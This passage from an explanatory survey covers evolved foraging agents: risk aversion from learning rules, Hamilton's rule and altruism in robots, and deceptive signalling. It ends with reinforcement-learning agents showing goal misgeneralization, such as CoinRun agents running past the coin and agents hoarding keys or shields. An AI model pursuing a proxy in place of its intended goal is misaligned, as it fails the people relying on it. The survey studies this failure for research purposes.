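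The evidence on how often this drive evolves is much weaker. The gathering test used five sets of starting positions, but every forager had the same evolved network, so all five results come from a single evolutionary run. Chaturvedi and colleagues report that the strength of the effect varied when they repeated the training from other random seeds.

Removing the food patches showed that foragers approach each other even when no food is nearby, consistent with the proposed explanation that neighbours had become a proxy for food. This result doesn't quite demonstrate goal misgeneralization, because that world had no food to find, whatever a forager pursued. A stronger test would put stationary decoy foragers on bare ground and a food patch elsewhere within reach. If hungry foragers went to the decoys and ignored the patch, their attraction to other foragers would be keeping them from food.

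## Risk aversion in evolved learners

A learner can prefer a steady food supply to a variable one with the same average even if it values every drop of food equally and has no attitude to risk. Theories of foraging under risk usually explain this preference by what food is worth to the animal. If a second drop of nectar is worth less to a bee than the first, the steady supply is better for the bee, and a bee that prefers it is risk averse.

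Niv and colleagues bred their simulated bees to explain an experiment that the biologist Leslie Real ran with live bumblebees. Every blue flower held 2 microlitres of sugar solution, while a third of the yellow flowers held 6 microlitres and the rest held none. Both colours held the same amount on average, but the bumblebees made about 85 per cent of their visits to blue flowers.

### What the simulated bees learned

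In the simulated fields, every flower of one colour held 0.7 microlitres of nectar, while a fifth of the flowers of the other colour held 1 microlitre and the rest held none. The colours' roles were assigned at random in each generation and swapped partway through each bee's life. An inherited colour preference was therefore useless, and a bee could do well only by learning.

The five successful runs improved in two jumps. First, bees stopped landing on bare ground. Later, eight genes changed almost together and gave the bees a network that learned from nectar. In simplified form, its learning rule is

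W ← W + η(R − W).

W is the amount of nectar the bee expects from a colour, R is the amount it has just found, and η is the learning rate, which evolved to about 0.8. A bee that expects 0.5 microlitres and finds an empty flower lowers its expectation to 0.5 + 0.8 × (0 − 0.5) = 0.1. Learning this fast was useful in fields where the colours could swap at any time. The rule has no term for risk, and R is the plain amount of nectar, unlike the distorted rewards that evolved in some other experiments.

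Niv and colleagues then tested 200 evolved bees, 40 from each successful run, in a field where flowers of both colours held an average of 0.5 microlitres. One colour always held that amount, while the other held 1 microlitre in half its flowers. The bees clearly preferred the steady colour. The control bees, which had evolved with steady amounts of 0.8 and 0.3 microlitres, did too. When the researchers tried to breed bees in fields where both colours varied, no learning evolved even after thousands of generations.

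Fast learning also led the bees to collect less nectar than they could have. When one colour held nectar in 80 per cent of its flowers and the other in 40 per cent, the bees visited the better colour nearly twice as often as the other. That ratio yields about 0.67 microlitres per visit, whereas always choosing the better colour would yield 0.8.

### Why bad luck lasts longer than good luck

While a bee avoids a colour after finding an empty flower, it cannot discover that the next flower of that colour is full. After a lucky visit, it soon returns to the colour and learns whether its luck has changed. Its low estimates of a colour's reward therefore last longer than its high ones.

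The mathematical account by Niv and colleagues makes this precise. Let p(W) be the chance that a bee visits the variable colour on a given flight when it expects W from it. The average wait until the next such visit is 1/p(W) flights, and W stays the same during the wait. The long-run share of visits to the variable colour is therefore

f = 1 / E[1/p(W)],

where E is the average over the values W takes after visits. Suppose a bee remembers only its last visit, and returns to the variable colour with probability 0.8 after a full flower and 0.2 after an empty one. The average waits are 1.25 and 5 flights, or 3.125 overall, so only 32 per cent of its visits go to the variable colour. If slower learning kept the two probabilities at 0.55 and 0.45, the share would be 49.5 per cent.

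Niv and colleagues prove that learners with higher learning rates choose the variable option less often, and that any learner with a rate above zero chooses it less than half the time when both options give the same average reward. The proof makes mild assumptions about how expectations affect choices, and it covers only choices between a variable reward and a constant one. In simulations with fixed learning rates, learners with higher rates also chose the variable option less often.

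They also put the network of an evolved bee into a small wheeled robot with a camera, which foraged in a 70 by 35 centimetre arena with coloured flowers along the walls. The robot learned quickly and avoided the variable colour. The demonstration covered only 20 foraging trials, but it shows that the effect doesn't depend on the simulation's time steps.

Risk aversion can emerge without fast forgetting, too. Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, analysed epsilon-greedy, a standard algorithm that keeps a simple average of all the rewards from each option. It usually picks the option with the highest average and occasionally explores by picking at random. Suppose one lever always gives 0 and another gives 1 or −1 with equal chance. While the second lever's average is above zero, the algorithm pulls it almost every time, so the average keeps changing and soon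 falls below zero. It then stays there much longer, because the algorithm pulls that lever only when exploring. Haupt and Narayanan prove that, if exploration fades slowly enough, the probability of choosing the safe lever approaches one. For a while, the algorithm can avoid a risky option even when that option gives a higher reward on average.

Their two corrections confirm the cause. One gives more weight to rewards from choices the algorithm was unlikely to make, and the other adds a bonus to the estimate of any option it has rarely tried. Under suitable conditions, either correction makes the algorithm indifferent to risk without changing how much a reward is worth. Some of the simulated bees had evolved something similar to the bonus. Under their full learning rule, each visit to one colour could also raise the reward they expected from the other, which brought them back to that other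 colour sooner. In three of the five successful runs, however, almost no bees in the last generation did this.

### Separate rates for good and bad surprises

A learner can also respond differently to good and bad surprises. The update rule then has two learning rates:

V ← V + α₊(R − V) if R is at least V,

V ← V + α₋(R − V) if R is less than V.

V is the learned value of an option and R the payoff it has just given. Take a risky option that pays 10 or 0 with equal chance, and an agent with a rate of 0.2 for good surprises and 0.8 for bad ones. If the agent keeps trying the option, V settles around the point where upward and downward steps balance:

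0.2 × (10 − V) = 0.8 × V, which gives V = 2.

The option pays 5 on average, but V averages only 2 in the long run. From 2, a win raises V to 3.6 and a loss lowers it to 0.4. A safe option that pays 4 therefore looks better most of the time, and the agent loses an average of one unit each time it chooses it. If the two rates were swapped, V would average about 8, and the agent would prefer the gamble to a safe 7.

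If an agent learns at the same rate from good and bad surprises, its estimate of the gamble balances at 5, whatever that rate is. Such an agent becomes risk averse only through the sampling problem. An agent that learns faster from bad surprises undervalues the gamble even if it sees every outcome. Both effects can operate together in an agent that chooses freely.

### Seventy tasks, one at a time

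Homma and Takezawa (2024), in *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms*, let the two rates evolve. Each agent inherited both rates and a third number that set how consistently it chose the option with the higher learned value. It started by valuing both options at zero, then made 500 choices between them. Each option's payoffs followed a bell curve, and the two averages differed by 20 points. The "safe" option's payoffs varied less than the risky one's. The safe option had the higher average in 35 of the 70 tasks, and the risky option did in the other 35. For each task, the researchers ran ten populations of 10,000 agents for 5,000 generations.

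The populations evolved to choose the better option in nearly every task. In tasks where the safer option was better, the average learning rate for bad surprises rose from 0.5 to between 0.63 and 0.93, while the rate for good surprises stayed near 0.5. In tasks where the riskier option was better, the rate for bad surprises fell below 0.25 in most cases, and it ended below the rate for good surprises in all but three.

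Choosing well was harder when the risky option was better. Agents in the first generation, which had random learning rates, already chose well when the safe option was better. When the risky option was better, they chose the safe one between 9 and 63 per cent of the time, depending on the task. Homma and Takezawa found the reason by testing combinations of learning rates across their whole range. When the safe option was better, nearly every combination worked unless the rate for worse-than-expected outcomes was close to zero. When the risky option was better, success depended strongly on keeping that rate low, because an agent that reacts sharply to one bad outcome abandons the best option.

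The agents' initial estimates of the payoffs also mattered. When all the payoffs were well above zero, an agent that tried the safe option first found it much better than expected and could get stuck choosing it. In those tasks, evolution favoured agents that chose more randomly, because they were more likely to try the alternatives.

### Agents for which risk had never paid

Homma and Takezawa also gave each agent four separate tasks during its life, and the agent used the same inherited rates for all four. The number of tasks that rewarded risk ranged from zero to four. For each of these five mixtures, they ran 100 simulations of 1,000 agents, each with its own set of tasks.

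Populations that faced both kinds of task evolved an average learning rate for bad surprises between 0.13 and 0.32, lower than their average rate for good surprises. Instead of a fixed attitude to risk, the agents inherited learning rates that let them learn to choose the risky option where it gave more reward and the safe option where that gave more.

The populations that evolved without any task that rewarded risk are the most informative about transfer. They were the only ones whose learning rate for bad surprises did not fall below its starting average. Homma and Takezawa then tested them on tasks where the riskier option was more rewarding. First-generation agents had chosen the safer option in such tasks about 38 per cent of the time. Populations that had encountered these tasks while evolving chose it much less often, and the researchers conclude that agents need experience of both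 kinds of task to choose well in both.

Evolving only on tasks that favored risk did less harm. These agents were at most slightly worse than their ancestors at tasks that favored safety, because nearly any learning rates work on those tasks. Leaving one kind of task out of a population's evolution can therefore do almost no harm or considerable harm, depending on the kind.

When an agent with a high learning rate for bad surprises avoids a profitable gamble, this is better described as a capability failure than as goal misgeneralization. Its choices alone could suggest that it values safety, but it still learns only from payoffs and favours the option it rates higher. Its estimate is wrong because it stopped collecting the evidence that would correct it. The failure is unusual because more time in the task may not help an agent that no longer tries the risky option.

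The researchers also took 100,000 evolved agents from each mixture and offered them pairs of options with equal average payoffs. When payoffs were mostly gains, the largest group of agents almost always chose the safe option, and the next largest almost always chose the risky one. When payoffs were mostly losses, more agents took risks. The share of agents that were more risk averse with gains than with losses was 45 per cent among those that had evolved with one risk-rewarding task, 52 per cent with two and 55 per cent with three. Homma and Takezawa compare this to prospect theory, in which people avoid risk over gains and seek it over losses.

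These agents mostly had a higher learning rate for good surprises than for bad ones, which on its own should make them overvalue gambles. Many still avoided gambles over gains, so which rate is higher does not determine behaviour. A version with a single learning rate performed about as well and showed almost the same shift between gains and losses (44, 50 and 53 per cent). Unequal rates were therefore not necessary for this pattern, and limited sampling from a starting value of zero could explain much of it.

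### Selection in small groups

Risk aversion can also evolve in agents that do not learn. In *Risk aversion as an evolutionary adaptation* (Hintze, Olson and colleagues, 2013), each agent inherits a single number χ between 0 and 1 and gambles once in its life. It receives 1/χ with probability χ and nothing otherwise, so the average payoff is 1 for every χ. An agent's payoff is its fitness, and its chance of being a parent is proportional to that fitness. One child in a hundred receives a new, random χ.

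Without selection, χ should average 0.5. In 1,000 runs with populations of 100, it averaged 0.69 after 950 generations, so agents tended to prefer the safer gambles. In populations of 5,000 or 10,000, the preference was weak or absent. Even in small populations, strategies varied widely and some agents took extreme risks.

Population size matters because the number of places in the next generation is fixed. Suppose one agent has a one-in-a-hundred chance of a payoff of 100, and 99 others always receive 1. If it wins, it holds 100 of the 199 units of payoff and has about 50 children, not 100. Its expected number of children is therefore about 0.5, although its expected payoff is 1. Among 9,999 safe agents, the same win would bring about 99 children, and the disadvantage would almost disappear. The population geneticist John Gillespie had proposed an approximate formula for this effect:

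effective fitness = μ − σ²/N,

where μ is the average payoff, σ² its variance and N the population size. For χ = 0.1, the variance is 9, so effective fitness is 0.91 in a population of 100 and 0.9991 in one of 10,000. In one test with 50 agents, the advantage of safe strategies was only about half of what the formula predicts.

Hintze and colleagues then divided 16,384 agents into 128 groups of 128. Risk aversion evolved as it did in small populations, even when half the agents in each group moved every generation. This happened because agents competed for places only within their current group. Risk aversion weakened when agents received a large guaranteed payoff in addition to the gamble, or when they repeated the gamble several times in a lifetime, because a risky strategy's total payoff varies less relative to its size over repeated gambles.

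Kolodny and Stern (2017), in *Evolution of risk preference is determined by reproduction dynamics, life history*, found a much weaker effect. Half their agents always received 10, and half received 5 or 15 with equal chance. Each simulation ran until one type had taken over. The safe type won in only 53 to 56 per cent of runs, and its success did not differ detectably between populations of 10 and 1,000. With ten decisions per lifetime, it had no detectable advantage.

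Kolodny and Stern attribute the disagreement about population size to small differences in the dynamics. Mutation is probably one of them. As a population grows, safety gives a smaller advantage in each generation, but one type also takes longer to replace the other. In a simulation without mutation, the weaker advantage therefore has more time to act. Hintze and colleagues added new random strategies at a constant rate, which could outweigh the weak selection in a large population. The gambles also differed, since χ allowed far more extreme risks than 5 or 15.

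The rule that turns payoffs into offspring can reverse the result. When only the top-scoring 10 per cent reproduced, gambling prevailed, because nearly all the top scorers were gamblers who had received 15. When the top 75 per cent reproduced, safety prevailed. An experimenter who breeds only from the best performers may therefore select for risk-taking without intending to. But breeding from the top scorers does not always favour gambling. With the top 20 per cent reproducing, safety prevailed in nearly all runs if the gamble paid 25 one time in ten and 8.33 otherwise, because too few gamblers received 25 to fill the breeding places.

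### Telling the two causes apart

Learning explains the risk aversion of Niv and colleagues' bees much better than population size does. The bees evolved in populations of 100, a size at which Hintze and colleagues found risk aversion without any learning, but each bee made 100 flights, far more than the ten decisions that removed the effect in Kolodny and Stern's simulations. The control bees are stronger evidence, because they evolved without a variable flower for selection to act against.

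Several observations in a new population would help distinguish between the explanations. The table shows what each explanation predicts when the risky and safe options yield the same average reward.

| Observation or change | If aversion is a by-product of learning | If small groups selected an inherited strategy |
|---|---|---|
| First choice, before any payoff | No preference | Already favours the safe option |
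| Evolution without variable options | Aversion still appears when agents first meet them | No aversion evolves |
| Many risky choices per lifetime during evolution | Aversion can remain | Aversion fades |
| Larger groups during evolution, with continuing mutation | Little change | Aversion weakens |
| A lower learning rate for bad surprises in adult agents | Aversion weakens | No change |
| Agents also see what the rejected option would have paid | Weakens if poor sampling is the cause, remains if unequal rates are | No change |

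The last row follows from the worked example. An agent that sees every payoff no longer has a sampling problem, but learning rates of 0.2 and 0.8 still lead it to value the gamble at 2. Homma and Takezawa note that seeing every payoff would weaken selection for a low learning rate for bad surprises, since that low rate mainly keeps agents from abandoning the risky option too early.

The two causes can combine. Small groups might favour a high learning rate for bad surprises because it makes lifetime payoffs less variable. These agents would have no preference at birth and would become less cautious if a researcher lowered that rate, so tests on living agents would suggest that learning caused their caution. Only tests that change the conditions of evolution could show that evolving in small groups had favoured the high rate. None of these experiments varied group size in a population whose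 learning rates could evolve.

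## Altruism and reciprocity among foraging robots

An altruistic act lowers the fitness of the agent that performs it and raises the fitness of another. Selection can still favour such acts when the recipients are likely to carry the same genes as the helper, and under this condition altruism evolved reliably in experiments with simulated robots. Most of these robots could not tell a relative from a stranger, so it is unclear whether they had evolved anything like a concern for kin.

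### Hamilton's rule

The biologist W. D. Hamilton published the standard explanation of altruism in 1964. A gene for helping spreads if

r × b > c,

where c is the fitness the helper loses, b is the fitness the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness. Relatedness measures how much more alike two individuals are genetically than two random members of the population. It is 0 for a random pair and 1 for clones.

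Suppose helping costs the helper one offspring and gives the recipient three more. At a relatedness of 0.5, the weighted benefit is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which exceeds the cost of 1, so helping spreads. At a relatedness of 0.2, the weighted benefit is 0.6, so helping dies out. The threshold is a relatedness equal to the cost divided by the benefit (r = c/b), which is one third in this example.

The rule predicts which genes will spread and doesn't require the helper to calculate anything. The theory behind it, inclusive fitness, counts an individual's effects on its relatives' reproduction as well as its own. Biologists still argue about the theory, and Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, defend it against recent proposals to replace it in textbooks.

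### Robots that could give food away

The costs and benefits of helping are very hard to measure in animals. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, avoided this problem by choosing their values in a simulation. Groups of eight small wheeled robots pushed food items towards the white wall of a half-metre arena. Each robot's 33 genes set the connections of a small neural network. Two of the network's outputs drove the wheels, and the third determined whether the robot kept the reward for an item it delivered. A robot earned c points for each item it kept. If it shared an item, it earned nothing and the other seven robots split b points equally.

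The researchers controlled relatedness by cloning genomes. A group of eight copies of one genome had a relatedness of 1, and a group of eight randomly chosen genomes had a relatedness of 0. Mixtures fell in between. For example, seven copies of one genome and one of another had a relatedness of about 0.75. The researchers combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit and ran each combination 20 times, for a total of 500 runs. Each run had 200 groups and lasted 500 generations.

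As Hamilton's rule predicts, robots evolved to share nearly all their food when r was greater than c/b and almost none when it was smaller. When the two were equal, average sharing stayed near its starting level of 50 per cent, but populations differed from one another over ten times as much as in the other treatments. This also fits the rule, because neither sharing nor keeping food then has an advantage, so chance determines which one spreads.

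Hamilton's original derivation assumed that genes have small, independent effects, but his rule held in this experiment even though the robots' genes violated that assumption. A single mutation changed foraging performance by more than a quarter in over 40 per cent of the robots tested, and its effect depended on another gene in almost 60 per cent of cases. In other respects, the experiment's setup suited the rule. The value of a gift did not depend on what other robots gave, and one output of the network controlled sharing, so helping took no skill beyond foraging.

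### Freeing a stuck partner

Helping took skill in *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* (André and Nolfi, 2016). Two simulated robots foraged together in an arena with two food sources. Occasionally, one got stuck and changed colour from green to blue. Left alone, it broke free after 2,000 time steps on average. It broke free five times faster if its partner came within a centimetre and waited there, but the partner could not forage while it waited.

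André and Nolfi evolved populations of 100 robots under two conditions, running each ten times for 500 generations. In one condition, each robot foraged with a clone of itself, and in the other, with a random member of the population. Helping became common among the clones. In all ten runs with unrelated partners, the robots became good foragers but hardly ever helped.

A robot might free its partner by bumping into it by accident, so the researchers also measured helping when the partner was invisible. The best robots from the runs with clones had a helping rate of 0.15 with a visible partner and 0.04 with an invisible one, so they were seeking the partner out. The best robots from the runs with unrelated robots had a rate of 0.006 with a visible partner and 0.04 with an invisible one. They helped less often than chance because they steered away from stuck partners, which are hard to get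 clear of after a collision. The runs with clones therefore produced a drive to approach stuck robots, and the runs with unrelated robots produced a drive to avoid them.

### Why reciprocity did not evolve

In theory, unrelated animals could keep helping each other through reciprocity, in which each helps only partners that have helped it. To make reciprocity possible, André and Nolfi gave unrelated robots an extra input showing how often their current partner had freed them when they were stuck. Each robot kept the same partner throughout a trial, so it did not need to recognize individuals. After ten runs of 2,000 generations, the robots did not help significantly more than robots without this memory, and they treated partners the same whether or not those partners had helped them.

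Reciprocity may not have evolved because the network could not produce it, or because it gave no advantage in this world. The researchers ruled out the first explanation by breeding for reciprocity directly. They raised a robot's score when it helped while its memory input was high, and lowered the score when it helped while the input was low. After 1,500 generations they had an efficient conditional helper, which they named Reciprocator. They also bred Selfish, which almost never helped, and Helper, which always did. The table shows the average payoff to the robot named in each row.

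| Robot | With Selfish | With Helper | With Reciprocator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 152 | 205 | 160 |
| Helper | 132 | 198 | 175 |
| Reciprocator | 147 | 203 | 173 |

A lone Reciprocator among Selfish robots does slightly worse than they do, scoring 147 against 152. It gains when it meets its own kind, where it scores 173 and a Selfish robot would score 160. If x is the share of Reciprocators in a population that is otherwise Selfish, they come out ahead when

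13x > 5(1 − x),

or when x is more than 5/18, a little over a quarter of the population. So reciprocity could pay, but only once it was already fairly common. When the researchers inserted about one ready-made Reciprocator per generation into evolving populations, reciprocity lasted in all 15 simulations.

Reciprocity had to evolve from separate parts, and the early versions worked poorly. The ten populations with memory did contain a few robots whose helping depended on past help, but some were so drawn to their partner that they neglected to eat, and others collided with it and could not separate. Normally selection would refine a clumsy new behaviour step by step. Here it could not, because a slightly better reciprocator gains only if it meets other reciprocators. André and Nolfi bred 62 reciprocating genomes that were as similar as possible to the Selfish one, and even the closest differed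 from it at 15 places. Their search may have missed a shorter route, but a single mutation is very unlikely to be enough.

Clones avoided this problem, although they also had to learn to approach a partner without ramming it. A clone that helped slightly better had a partner with the same improvement, so each small step brought an immediate benefit.

Reciprocity did not evolve from unconditional helping. When the researchers founded ten populations with the Helper genome and let them evolve with unrelated partners, helping declined quickly, before any robot made it conditional. The researchers still think reciprocity can evolve, since some animals practise it. They suggest that it may begin where a little cooperation already exists for other reasons and is more beneficial when others cooperate too, but these simulations did not test that idea.

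### Signals to relatives and to competitors

Sharing information can also be altruistic. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) reviews experiments in which robots could show others where food was, but doing so increased competition for it. In the main experiment, reported in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (Floreano, Mitri and colleagues, 2007), colonies of ten robots searched an arena containing food and poison. Both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at close range. Robots could also emit blue light. Emitting it carried no direct penalty, but only eight robots fitted around the food, so a robot that attracted others risked being pushed out.

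When colonies consisted of clones and the researchers bred from the best colonies, useful signals evolved. In 12 of 20 runs, robots lit up blue near food and approached blue light. In the other eight, they lit up near poison, and in seven of those they avoided blue light. Signalling near food worked better, but no population switched to it in the last 200 generations. A robot that changed its signal while the others kept their old response would have sent them the wrong way.

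When colonies consisted of unrelated robots and the best individuals became parents, the robots evolved misleading signals. In all 20 runs they tended to light up far from the food, yet in 17 runs they were still attracted to blue light. These colonies did worse than colonies whose lights the researchers had disabled. Floreano and colleagues call the signalling deceptive, which describes its effect rather than an intention, since each robot's network had only 30 connections.

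The robots' attraction to a misleading light probably evolved when the light was still a good proxy for food. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, followed 20 populations of competing robots generation by generation. At first the robots flashed at random. As they got better at finding food and staying there, more of them gathered around it, so blue light was brightest near food and approaching it helped robots find food. Because of the crowding, selection then favoured robots that went dark while feeding. The information in the light peaked at generation 16 and fell sharply over the next 30 generations.

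Lighting up near food never disappeared completely. In the last ten generations, 61.5 per cent of robots never did it, but 11.2 per cent did it more than half the time, and the average robot was still slightly attracted to blue light. Once the light became a poor guide to food, other robots responded to it less. A robot that lit up while feeding therefore lost less by doing so, and selection against the behavior weakened before eliminating it.

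Relatedness between these extremes had intermediate effects. In *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2011), robots evolved at five levels of relatedness, with 30 runs at each. As relatedness rose, signals indicated the direction of food more reliably, and groups with more reliable signals foraged better. When the researchers made robots blind to blue light, relatedness no longer had a detectable effect on foraging, so its benefit had come through the signals.

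All these comparisons are between populations that evolved separately. None of them tested how robots that had evolved honest signals among clones would signal to competitors.

### Concern for kin or a fixed habit

A drive to help kin specifically should depend on who the recipient is. Waibel and colleagues' robots could not tell, because they all looked identical, started in random positions and could not remember earlier encounters. They evolved a tendency to share, which was beneficial because of how the researchers had assembled the groups. The clones that freed stuck partners could not tell kin from strangers either, since a stuck stranger would have turned the same blue.

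Useful signals evolved even in colonies of unrelated robots when Floreano and colleagues bred from all the members of the best colonies. This was because a robot that helped its colony improved its own chance of becoming a parent.

Agents that can identify their young could evolve something closer to concern for kin. In *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*, Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues (2024) simulated up to 2,500 agents that fed on plants and could pass energy to whichever agent stood in front of them. The simulation had no fitness score. Each agent could see which others were infants and which were its own offspring. The researchers made infancy harder in several ways, such as reducing the energy infants got from plants, and ran each setting 20 times.

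Agents fed others more often, and directed more of the food to their own offspring, where being fed lengthened an infant's life more. Because parents often stand near their young, the researchers measured selectivity as the share of feeding that went to offspring minus the share of offspring among the agents that others happened to face. If those shares were 50 and 30 per cent, selectivity was 20 percentage points. The benefit of being fed accounted for only about 12 per cent of the variation in selectivity (on a logarithmic scale).

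Taylor-Davies and colleagues then repeated the evolution, removing one source of information each time. Hiding which infants were an agent's own weakened the link between benefit and feeding. Placing newborns at random locations weakened it more, even though parents could still identify their own. Nearness had evidently served as a proxy for kinship. The researchers did not surround already evolved parents with strangers' infants, which would have shown how far the parents relied on nearness.

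### How Avida programs picked recipients

*Selective pressures for accurate altruism targeting* (Clune, Goldsby and colleagues, 2010) compared ways of choosing whom to help. The Avida programs could give energy to neighbours up to 100 times. Each gift took 5 units from the giver and gave the recipient 50. The researchers added instructions that differed only in who received the gift, and ran every experiment 50 times.

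Programs evolved to give to parents and offspring nearly 100 times each, while selection worked against giving to random neighbours. When programs also had an instruction for giving only to those at least 85 per cent identical to themselves, they used it about 90 times on average and the one for parents and offspring fewer than ten times. Close relatives don't always inherit the same helping code, and genetic similarity was a better guide to which programs had it.

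The most direct way to choose whom to help would be to check for the helping gene itself. Biologists call a gene that directs help to its own carriers a green-beard gene, after an imaginary gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them help anyone else who has one. Clune and colleagues wrote an instruction that made a program give only to programs that had used the same instruction at least once. It failed to displace giving by similarity, because a program could qualify with one gift and then receive many. When the researchers raised the number of gifts needed to qualify, programs gave only about that many. Green-beard giving won only when the requirement was 100, or when programs gave just to others that had given exactly as often as they had.

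In that last case, givers and recipients differed by about 53 changes in genomes of 100 instructions, compared with 14 when programs gave to kin. Selection therefore favoured help to programs with matching helping behaviour even when the rest of their code was very different. Kinship had been useful as a sign of shared helping genes, but programs evolved to stop relying on it when a better sign was available.

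Each giving instruction found a suitable recipient automatically. Evolution adjusted how often programs ran the instruction, but the programs did not evolve the ability to recognize other programs. A program that gave to kin would give nothing to strangers, but only because the researchers had written the instruction that way. Every run began with programs that gave nothing, and none of the experiments moved evolved givers to new neighbours.

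Engineers have also written Hamilton's rule directly into controllers. *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) defines relatedness by agents' tasks and goals, and *Cooperative Risk-Aware Exploration in Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems Using Algorithmic Altruism* (2026) uses a similar condition to weigh a robot's own loss against the gain to others. A machine that calculates relatedness this way could adjust when its partners change, unlike evolved robots that have no information about kinship.

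### Helpers among strangers

Waibel and colleagues did not test their evolved sharers in new groups, and André and Nolfi did not pair robots from the clone runs with strangers. The payoff table comes close to such a test. The Helper's payoff fell from 198 with another Helper to 132 with a Selfish partner, while the Selfish robot's payoff rose from 152 with another Selfish robot to 205 with a Helper. The Helper evidently kept helping a partner that gave nothing back. But the researchers had bred the Helper by rewarding help directly, so its payoffs show how much a robot loses by helping unconditionally, not what behavior evolves among clones.

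Wischmann, Floreano and Keller (2012) ran the closest thing to a transfer test with new partners, in *Historical contingency affects signaling strategies and competitive abilities in evolving populations*. They evolved 20 populations of signalling robots in groups of 20 clones for 1,000 generations. In 11 populations, robots showed one colour at the food. In the other nine, they also showed a second colour elsewhere, which indicated that there was no food there. For every pair of populations, the researchers then put ten robots from each together.

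Among clones, robots with one signal foraged better than robots with two, scoring 0.196 against 0.168. Among strangers they foraged worse, as their score fell by 44 per cent, to 0.111, while the score of robots with two signals fell by 16 per cent, to 0.14. Misplaced generosity may not explain the whole drop, because populations could use different colours for food, and some robots may have misread the strangers' signals.

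*Emergence of Swarming Behavior* describes simulated foragers that evolved to gather in clusters using signals that took energy to produce. During a run, the researchers picked five agents and set the connections to their signal output to zero, leaving the rest of their networks unchanged. These silent agents could still follow the others' signals without spending energy on their own. Their descendants gradually replaced the signallers, and the clusters disappeared as the signals did.

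## Trained game agents that pursue the wrong goal in new levels

Most of the evolution experiments kept agents in the kind of world that had shaped them, so we often have to infer how their drives would transfer. Langosco and colleagues' 2022 experiments tested transfer directly. They used reinforcement learning to train game-playing agents in levels where the intended goal and a simpler one called for the same behaviour, then changed the levels so that the two goals called for different behaviour. These agents had no ancestors or inherited reward, but as training adjusted their networks towards whatever scored well, they acquired tendencies much like those of the evolved agents.

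### A coin at the end of every level

In CoinRun, a platform game, the agent starts at the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points when it reaches a coin. The researchers trained it on 100,000 computer-generated levels with different layouts, so it couldn't succeed by memorizing a sequence of moves. In every training level, though, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. In the test levels, the coin was at a random place within reach. The agent still jumped and dodged competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

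An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes hit it by accident. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often this would happen if the coin were invisible. Their agents hit the coin more often than this estimate, so the coin may have influenced them somewhat. But when Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, their agent scored almost the same whether or not the coin was visible.

The agent could have been seeking either the right-hand side or the wall. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues let it pass through the end wall. It ran straight through all 114 times it got there, so it was apparently just moving right. The network also had an output called the critic, which estimated future reward and guided the training of the agent's actions. This estimate peaked just before the wall and did not discernibly change when a coin was visible. Someone who had looked only at the critic's estimates,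 as Batali and Grundy looked at their agents' inherited evaluations, would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

### Keys, corners and colours

In the keys-and-chests task, an agent moves through a maze, picks up keys and uses one key to open each chest. Only opening a chest earns a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. There, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it was carrying.

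Keys play a similar role to water in the hunger-and-thirst experiment by Singh and colleagues, where an agent had to drink before it could eat. In both cases, the agent came to pursue a necessary step towards success. The preference for keys reduced the agent's reward only when there were fewer chests than keys.

In two other mazes, the researchers separated goals that had coincided during training. One agent, trained with the cheese always in the upper right corner, still went to that corner after the researchers moved the cheese. Another agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, favouring colour over shape. The training levels gave it no reason to prefer either, so this counts as goal misgeneralization only if the designers meant "lines" rather than "yellow things".

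### Shields without monsters and a grid without trees

Shah and colleagues changed the length of the game instead of its layout. Their agent moved around a 14-by-14 grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters. It gained a point for each apple and lost one when a monster hit it, unless it carried a shield. In that case, the collision destroyed both the shield and the monster. Shields earned no points, so the best strategy was to collect them while monsters remained and then concentrate on apples.

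The main agent trained on games of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always present. In test games of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Its behaviour fell between the intended strategy and always preferring shields. Agents that trained on games of 100 steps had experienced periods without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents that trained on the full 200 steps.

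The shield-collecting agent had enough information to learn that shields were worthless by themselves, since it had never gained a point from one. But preferring shields barely lowered its score during training, because monsters were nearly always present.

In a second grid, the agent earned a point for each tree it chopped down. At each step, the chance that a new tree would grow depended on n, the number still standing:

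r = max(0.000001, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log 11).

A new tree appears on about 29 per cent of steps when nine trees are left, about 9 per cent when one is left, and one step in a million when none are. The agent learned continuously, without being reset to a fresh grid. At first it chopped so clumsily that any improvement increased its reward. Once it chopped well, it usually cleared the whole grid and earned almost nothing for a long time, before eventually learning to leave enough trees standing. When the researchers set the minimum growth rate to zero, the trees never came back.

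The agent, rather than an experimenter, changed this world by getting better, much as the foragers in Bejjani and colleagues' work moved their own food supply inland. This is a less clear case of goal misgeneralization than the shield example, because the agent needed a long period of learning, not just a little more tuning, before it could chop sustainably.

A third agent, which nobody had designed to fail, had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from game to game. During training, a partner often showed it the right order. Shah and colleagues then paired it with a partner that took a wrong order. The agent kept following this partner despite repeated penalties, even though its inputs included its past rewards, and it did far worse than a policy of random moves. When they turned its view upside down instead, it got stuck, which was a capability failure.

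The table sets out the five cases. In each one, the agent sought something that had reliably accompanied reward.

| Agent | What it sought | What this stood for in training | When the two came apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The right-hand end | The coin | The coin could be anywhere |
| Keys and chests | Keys | More open chests | Keys outnumbered chests |
| Shield collector | Shields | Protection from monsters | The monsters were gone |
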